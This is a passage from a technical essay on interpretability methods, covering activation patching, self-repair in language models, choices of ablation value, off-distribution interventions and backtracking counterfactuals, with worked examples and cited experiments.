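be 1 if the hiker survives. When $R = 1$, survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder. But survival does not depend on the boulder, because without it the hiker would have survived anyway.

Mueller cites two conditions from Joseph Halpern that together guarantee transitivity: the first variable can produce every value of the middle one, and every path from the first variable to the outcome passes through the middle one. A single neuron or attention head will rarely meet these conditions, since many others influence the same targets and many paths bypass it. So if patching shows that $A$ affects $B$ and that $B$ affects the prediction, we still have to test whether $A$ affects the prediction. And $A$ may send a message to $B$ even if $A$ has no effect on the prediction.

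Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small language model. Earlier researchers had traced a circuit for continuing numbered lists by searching for components that affected the next token. In that circuit, a layer-3 feature promoted the next item in a sequence but had no incoming connections. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the outcome and found a chain of earlier features. Some detected particular numbers, others sequences of numbers, and others increasing sequences. The search also found features that were active inside citations, which may reflect the chosen texts more than counting. Testing every intermediate receiver finds more messages, but the resulting graph quickly becomes too large to interpret.

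### Joint removal, averages and contingencies

The simplest reply to Mueller is to change components together, but patching in both directions takes less compute. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats redundancy as an OR gate, whose output stays on if any input is on. Noising misses OR gates, but denoising finds them because restoring one input is enough. Denoising misses AND gates, however, because they need every input. The paper therefore uses both methods and classifies an edge as OR if only denoising finds it, AND if only noising does, and additive if both do.

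In a test of the classification on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, removing one edge of a supposed OR gate had little effect on the output. With AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two. Almost all the edges into the OR gates came from components with the same role in the circuit, as we would expect if those components were interchangeable. However, the method can misclassify additive edges if one search keeps many more edges than the other.

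This method can also confuse backup with redundancy. Let $W$ be 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, with a primary component $A = W$ and its backup $B = \max(W - A,\, 0)$. Removing $A$ from the original run changes nothing, but restoring it in the altered run raises $Y$ from 0 to 1, so the method classifies its edge as OR. $B$ is 0 in both runs, so patching it alone has no effect in either direction, and the method misses it.

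We can also average the effect of removing a component over many sets of other components already removed. Neuron Shapley does this, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) mentions. In the redundancy example, removing $A$ has no effect if we remove it first and lowers $Y$ by 1 if we remove it second, so removing $A$ lowers $Y$ by $\tfrac12$ on average. The same is true of $B$. The averages are also the same in the backup example, where $B$ contributes only after we remove $A$. Averaging therefore shows that both components can matter, but not which one supplied the value in the original run.

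Some definitions of actual causation let us fix other variables before we test $A$. These fixed settings are called contingencies. If we can fix variables only at their original values, $A$ is a cause in the backup example, but in the redundancy example only $A$ and $B$ together are a cause. If we can also set $B$ to 0, each is a cause by itself in the redundancy example. These definitions have to restrict the contingencies, because in a densely connected network almost any component could affect any later one under some setting of the rest. McGrath and colleagues suggest that Halpern's work on actual causation could help decide whether the component that normally acts is responsible or the ones that compensate for its loss, but they don't apply it.

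### The Hydra effect and self-repair

McGrath and colleagues compared direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla, using 1,209 prompts about facts. For each layer, they measured how much its output directly raised the logit of the most likely next token. To measure the total effect, they replaced that output with outputs from 15 other prompts and let the later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because the replacement could also disrupt later layers.

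The later layers were compensating. In the examples DeepMind's researchers show, replacing the output of one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more, which they call the Hydra effect after the monster that regrew its heads. Late MLPs, which normally lowered the logit of the likely token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off activations, but this model was trained without it.

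Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to single attention heads and ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Experiments found self-repair in many later layers across several models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

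Some of the repair needed no other head or neuron to respond. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after removal,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

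With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the change is $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they warn that the figure is imprecise.

They also traced part of the repair to neurons that oppose earlier components, a partial version of the cancellation described in the first section. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, removing the head lowers the logit by only $0.3x$. The head's total effect is small because the neuron was already cancelling most of its contribution, not because another component replaced it. In the backup example, the primary component had supplied the whole output.

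### Replacement or the end of opposition

Work from 2026 provides evidence for both explanations. Gong and colleagues removed the three Name Movers from GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. This lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also froze the backup heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The total loss was about 0.85, three times the loss when the backup heads could change. Freezing would have made no difference if the heads had only been redundant, so this is good evidence of backup.

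The cause of the backup heads' response is less clear. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that selected backup heads in Pythia-410M contributed more on average after researchers removed heads involved in retrieving information from the prompt. But when the researchers removed only the retrieval heads' direct contribution to the backup heads' inputs, the backup heads' contribution barely changed or fell slightly. The direct connection therefore does not explain the response, which may depend on components in between.

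Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair comes from influences present before any ablation. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They then moved these neurons' activations in steps between their values for a true statement and its false counterpart.

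Of the 81 directions tested, 68 changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those moved against it. If a later component switched on only after the signal had largely disappeared, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested on the indirect object task also changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and all seven moved against it.

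A straight line alone does not show that a component was opposing the signal before the intervention, because the backup $B = 1 - A$ also changes linearly with $A$ but is zero in the original run. The more relevant evidence is that some of the directions opposed the correct verdict before any intervention. Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task and one position in the text, so their results do not show that all self-repair works this way.

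Opposition between layers also appears in normal use. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers tend to write partly opposite vectors in five of seven model families. Both layers could have been responding to a shared input, so the researchers varied how much of one layer's output reached the next, from none to twice the normal amount. The next layer's opposition grew almost linearly with that amount, as expected if it responded directly to the output. When they removed the output, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing vector. They caution that such extreme changes do not occur in normal use, and that a separate self-repair mechanism could explain this last result.

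### The cost of testing groups

Testing every combination of components would show whether any group matters, but there are too many to test. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three and about $9 \times 10^{15}$ groups of eleven, which is the combined number of Name Movers and backups. There are about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible groups of any size. The model's 32,491 edges form about 528 million pairs.

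The effect of removing a large group of components also can't be predicted reliably from the effects of removing smaller groups. Gong and colleagues found that removing the Name Movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The sum can also be too high. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares removing five induction heads, the rest of their group, and the whole group. In four models, the effects of removing the two parts separately added up to well over the effect of removing the whole group.

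Gong and colleagues narrow the search by starting from components already known to be important. They measure the effect of removing each of the other heads, first with the known group present and then with it removed, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. With three known heads and 141 candidates, this takes 284 runs per prompt. The method ranked a documented backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they instead removed other groups of three heads, causing similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 per cent, so the result depended on which heads they removed.

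This shortcut needs a starting group, but Mueller points out that when two components are simultaneously redundant, removing only one of them doesn't show where to start. He suggests a greedy search as a compromise, and more varied prompts, because components that duplicate each other on one set of texts may have different effects on another.

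## Which replacement value to use

Whether researchers change one component or a whole group, they have to replace the original activation with another value. They measure the effect of one value relative to the other, so the choice of replacement can change the conclusion.

### What each value removes

Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, mean ablation sets it to its average over many prompts, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another prompt chosen at random. The replacement value can also come from a contrasting prompt that differs from the original only in the message, such as one name. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose optimal ablation, which uses the constant that changes the model's predictions least on average.

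Three small cases show how the results can differ. In the first, a component is always 5 and the receiver copies it. In the second, the component is $+1$ for one name and $-1$ for the other, and the receiver squares it. The third is the earlier example in which $A = M + 2K$ stores a name and a tense but $B$ reads only the tense. The table gives the average size of the change in the receiver.

| Replacement | $A = 5$, $Y = A$ | $A = \pm 1$, $Y = A^2$ | $A = M + 2K$, $B = K$ |
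|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Value from a random prompt | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Value from a prompt with the other name | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal constant | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Zero ablation tests whether the receiver depends on any part of the component's output, including a part that is the same for every input. A receiver can depend on that constant part even though it carries no information about the input. Mean ablation keeps the constant part and removes the variation. But if the mean is 0 and the component never outputs 0, mean ablation can change a receiver that is 1 on every normal input. Another option is to use the component's output from a different prompt. If the component stores both a name and a tense, a random prompt can change both, so the test can't separate their effects. A prompt that differs only in the name isolates the name's effect.

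*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral, and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. Mueller makes an exception for units whose default value is 0, such as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are learned so that few are active at a time. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) had to keep more components to maintain performance under zero ablation than under mean ablation. It explains that zeroing even an irrelevant component's output can disturb later components that read the same residual stream. Zero ablation can therefore make a component seem necessary for a task to which it contributes nothing.

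Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing adds false information, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or may contradict information from other components. Any replacement chosen independently of the input deletes all the information the component carried about it, but some replacements spoof more than others. The optimal constant does the least damage, because a random replacement's average damage is an average over constants and so can't be lower than the best constant's. Li and Janson therefore attribute any damage from zero, mean or resample ablation beyond that of the optimal constant to spoofing.

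The table compares the methods on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. The second column gives the damage from optimal ablation as a share of each method's damage, for the median attention head or MLP. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from contrasting prompts, in which three random names replaced the original ones.

| Replacement | Optimal ablation's damage as a share | Rank correlation with contrasting prompts |
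|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over contrasting prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Contrasting prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, about 89 per cent of the damage from zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value. Random values do more damage than the mean partly because of arithmetic. If the receiver is linear and we measure squared error, a random value $A'$ does exactly twice the damage of the mean, because $E[(A'-A)^2] = 2\,\text{var}(A)$.

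A replacement value that does less damage to the predictions does not necessarily give a more accurate measurement. The optimal constant may be a value that the component never takes, and the search can return any constant that preserves the predictions, regardless of how it does so. The optimal constant also cannot isolate one message, as the third case shows. Contrasting prompts can, but someone has to construct them for each task, and Li and Janson point out that suitable pairs may not exist for more general behaviour. Contrasting prompts also leave in place any information the two prompts share, some of which may help with the task.

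### Combinations that no input produces

A replacement value can be normal for its component but abnormal in combination with the other activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with natural activations that fill a disc of radius 1. The points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are both on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that some swap of this kind leaves the natural range for most shapes, the exception being a box with sides parallel to the axes.

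Grant and colleagues also measured three common techniques in trained models and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution. One adds the average difference between two classes to an activation, and another replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a subspace that produces the expected answer when researchers swap its contents between prompts. Grant and colleagues do not conclude that results from these techniques are wrong, because a shift that doesn't affect later computation is harmless to many claims.

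The shift matters when it activates a pathway that the network does not normally use. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, patching a direction turned on an inactive unit. Grant and colleagues give a similar example in which four activations feed three ReLU units. The units' outputs sum to a score, and a positive score means class A. The patch adds the average difference between the classes, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to each class B input.

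| Case | Activations | Hidden units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first input | $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ | $(0.25, 0, 0)$ | 0.25 |
| Class A, second input | $(0, 1, 1, 0)$ | $(0, 0.5, 0)$ | 0.5 |
| Class B, first input | $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ | $(0, 0, 0)$ | 0 |
| Class B, second input | $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ | $(0, 0, 0)$ | 0 |
| Class B, first input, patched | $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$ | $(0, 0, 0.5)$ | 0.5 |
| Class B, second input, patched | $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5)$ | $(0.25, 0, 0)$ | 0.25 |

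Both patches change the decision to class A. The first does so only through the third hidden unit, which is inactive on every natural input. The second also creates activations that no input produces, but the hidden units then take exactly the values they have on a natural class A input. So an unnatural activation can lead to either a normal or an abnormal computation.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched activations to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations. In the example, this stops the decision from changing, which they take as confirmation that the abnormal route was responsible. But the nearest mixture is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$ for both patches, and its score is 0. Moving the activations therefore also removes the effect of the second patch, which used a normal hidden state. Neither class A input produces this mixture, either.

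An abnormal route can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extension of the example, the first patch makes the network more likely to predict a third class. An additional signal of 0.8 from elsewhere is then enough to produce that prediction, whereas the unpatched network would need more than 1.25.

Another remedy is to train the intervention to stay close to natural activations. The counterfactual latent loss penalises the distance between the altered activation and an average of natural activations that have the intended values of the variables under study. On a synthetic task, Grant and colleagues found that a version of this loss reduced the distance between the natural and altered distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. It also reduced the distance in a 7-billion-parameter language model without lowering accuracy. They caution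 that a smaller distance lowers the risk of opening a hidden route but does not remove it.

### Detecting a wrong route

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance from natural activations reveals that an intervention has used a hidden route. They planted such routes in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit switched on only above a threshold that none of the test prompts reached, so the models' decisions on those prompts did not change. Turning the planted routes off then showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

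In one study, researchers ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, subject-verb agreement and choosing a pronoun of the right gender. They scored each measure by how often it ranked a success through a planted route above a normal success, where guessing gives 0.5. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so successes through the planted route tended to be closer to natural activations than normal successes. This distance did not score above 0.62 on either task.

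A test further downstream did better. It limits each later neuron to its range in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. Its score was 0.82 or higher when the planted routes pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. This result partly follows from the test's design, because for one type of planted route the limit switches the planted units off. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of activations was abnormal, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Moving the neurons towards similar natural activations before limiting them raised the score in some cases, but no version of the test was reliable.

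The experiments also give a reason for caution about methods that search for an effective intervention. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models whose planted routes visibly affected individual neurons, and 81 to 100 per cent of its successes depended mostly on those routes. It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent for one setting of the agreement task, in which DAS had to avoid the directions that normally carry the signal. These figures do not rule out the possibility that interventions combine neuron values in abnormal ways even when each value is within its usual range.

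These results are a problem for tools that rely on distance. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from the natural average exceeds 2. This distance accounts for the variance of each direction and the correlations between directions. In the planted-route experiments, it scored from 0.82 on one task in GPT-2 down to 0.32 on another in Qwen. The library labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least 10 per cent of the original difference between the answers, so a real message with a large effect could get this label. The threshold of 2 is also low for activations with many dimensions. Unless the distance is rescaled, a natural activation from a 64-dimensional Gaussian distribution has a typical Mahalanobis distance of about 8.

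### Why some unnatural combinations are necessary

Rejecting every combination that no input produces would be too strict. In the running example, where $B = cA + (1-c)W$, setting $A$ to $-W$ reveals $c$ because it breaks the natural agreement between $A$ and $W$. The values $A = -1$ and $W = +1$ each occur normally, but never together, and an experiment that avoided this combination could not separate the message from the shared input.

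A check on later activations could also reject the correct result here. At $c = \tfrac12$, setting $A$ to $-W$ gives $B = 0$, which never occurs on a normal input but is correct because half of $B$ comes through each route. An abnormal downstream value is a reason to look more closely, but it does not prove that the intervention has failed.

Still, the critics are right that breaking a correlation can switch on a different computation. Suppose that

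$$B = W - 2W\,\text{ReLU}(-AW).$$

On normal inputs, $AW = 1$, so the ReLU is off and $B$ reads $W$. If we set $A$ to $-W$, the ReLU turns on and $B$ becomes $-W$, just as it would if $B$ copied $A$. But in this design, $A$ affects $B$ only when it strongly disagrees with $W$. The response describes what the receiver's function would do, which may differ from what it does in ordinary use. The same is true of information flow, which averages over combinations that never occur.

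A smaller change distinguishes the two designs. Suppose $W = 1$ and we lower $A$ from 1 to 0.9. $B$ falls to 0.9 if it copies $A$, but stays at 1 in the design with the ReLU. Varying the size of the change is therefore a useful check, although small changes can miss real messages where a nonlinear function is flat. Inspecting the ReLU would also help, since it is active only during the intervention.

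### Suppressing neurons by moving the input

Bleher's method of moving the input, mentioned in the first section, avoids unnatural combinations altogether. Bleher calls it coherent counterfactual ablation, and it has three steps:

1. Choose an input and a group of neurons to suppress.
2. Move the input so that the active neurons in the group fall at equal rates, or as nearly as possible, using the smallest change in the input that does this. Continue until they are all zero.
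3. Repeat this for many inputs, and test whether another neuron's activation has changed by more than a small margin.

A link from the group to another neuron means the change passed the test. Bleher also records how much suppression was needed to make the change detectable. The links form a directed simplicial complex, a generalisation of a graph that also contains triangles and higher-dimensional shapes, which represent the effects of suppressing several neurons together.

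In one of the hand-built networks that sort points $(x, y)$ into quadrants, four first-layer neurons detect $x > 0$, $x < 0$, $y > 0$ and $y < 0$, and four second-layer neurons, one for each quadrant, combine their outputs. At the point $(2, 2)$, the detectors for $x > 0$ and $y > 0$ both output 2, and the neuron for the upper right quadrant outputs their sum, 4. The method suppresses the detector for $x > 0$ by moving the point to $(0, 2)$. The quadrant neuron's output falls to 2, which gives a link between the detector and the quadrant neuron that matches a real connection.

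To suppress the quadrant neuron, the method moves the point to $(0, 0)$. Both detectors then fall from 2 to 0, so links appear from the second layer back to the first. These and the corresponding forward links are the strong two-way links mentioned earlier, which were detectable after less than 1 per cent of the suppression. Setting the quadrant neuron to 0 directly would have left both detectors at 2.

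For each quadrant, Bleher found ten links and four triangles. Four of the links follow connections in the network, four run backwards, and two join neurons in the same layer. The links are the same in all four quadrants after relabelling the neurons, as expected in a symmetrical network. Established methods, including ACDC and edge attribution patching, kept all the links that follow real connections in 26 of Bleher's 32 comparisons across two hand-built networks. The backward and same-layer links have no counterpart in those methods.

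The complex also leaves out an important joint effect. The quadrant neuron responds to the combination of $x > 0$ and $y > 0$, but the complex has no triangle from the detectors for these two conditions to that neuron. The method tests a triangle only if its members are already linked, and the two detectors are not linked because suppressing one does not affect the other.

A larger complex was not a sign of learning either. Trained networks with this architecture had complexes of 24 to 220 elements, counting neurons, links and higher-dimensional shapes. On the same inputs, networks with random weights and near-chance accuracy had complexes of similar size. Five of the twelve untrained complexes were larger than the trained network's complex for the same quadrant, and for one quadrant the untrained sizes ranged from 8 to 419. In a second architecture, all twelve untrained complexes were smaller,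 but the largest had 327 elements, compared with 346 after training. This is unsurprising if many links come from the shared input, because every neuron in a random network also depends on the same two coordinates, so moving the point can change many neurons at once.

### Counterfactuals that leave the past alone and counterfactuals that revise it

In the running example, a shared input can also create a link in the forward direction. $W$ ranges from $-1$ to $+1$ and starts at 1, so $A$ and $B$ also start at 1. We can suppress $A$ by setting it to 0 directly or by moving $W$ until $A$ reaches 0.

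| $c$ | $B$ after setting $A$ to 0 | $B$ after moving $W$ until $A$ is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

At $c = 0$, $B$ does not depend on $A$, so setting $A$ to 0 leaves $B$ unchanged. Moving $W$ instead lowers $B$ to 0, which produces an apparent link from $A$ to $B$ even though no information passes between them. This apparent link is as strong as the one at $c = 1$, where $B$ depends on $A$ alone. Suppressing $B$ by moving $W$ would likewise produce an apparent link from $B$ to $A$.

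The two columns correspond to two kinds of counterfactual. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) starts from the premise that, in a deterministic system, an event could have turned out differently only if the laws or the starting conditions had been different. An interventional counterfactual keeps the starting conditions and overrides the law for one variable, while a backtracking counterfactual keeps all the laws and changes the starting conditions to account for the difference. Bleher does not use the term, but the coherent ablations are backtracking counterfactuals because they change the input and leave every function in the network in place.

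Von Kügelgen and colleagues give an example with three variables, each with its own background influence:

$$X = U_X, \qquad Y = X + U_Y, \qquad Z = X + Y + U_Z.$$

Suppose we observe $X = 1$, $Y = 2$ and $Z = 2$. The background values must be $U_X = 1$, $U_Y = 1$ and $U_Z = -1$. If an intervention had set $Y$ to 3, $X$ would still be 1 and $Z$ would be $1 + 3 - 1 = 3$. If we instead backtrack, we have to choose which background values changed to make $Y$ equal 3. Raising $U_X$ to 2 gives $X = 2$ and $Z = 2 + 3 - 1 = 4$. Raising $U_Y$ to 2 leaves $X$ at 1 and gives $Z = 3$, the same as the intervention. Raising both by 0.5 gives $Z = 3.5$. A backtracking counterfactual therefore needs a rule for choosing among these changes, such as Bleher's preference for the smallest change in the input.

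A network without internal noise has no counterpart to $U_Y$. An activation can differ only if the input differs, so backtracking cannot change a component without also changing its causes. By contrast, as *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) notes, an intervention in a causal model affects only the variables that come after it.

Both kinds of counterfactual have their uses. Von Kügelgen and colleagues quote the philosopher James Woodward, who considers backtracking counterfactuals appropriate for working out how the past would have had to differ, as in diagnosis, and non-backtracking ones for establishing whether one thing causes another. In a neural network, we can use backtracking to work out what else would have been different if the input had been one for which $A$ was inactive. To find out whether $A$ sends a message to $B$, we instead need to know what would happen to $B$ if $A$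 changed while the input stayed the same.

Patching from a contrasting prompt combines backtracking with intervention. Running the second prompt is the backtracking step, and it guarantees that some input can produce the sender's new value. Copying only that value into the original run is an intervention, which keeps the shared input fixed. The new value may still be unnatural alongside the rest of the original run, so it helps to choose prompts that differ in little besides the message.
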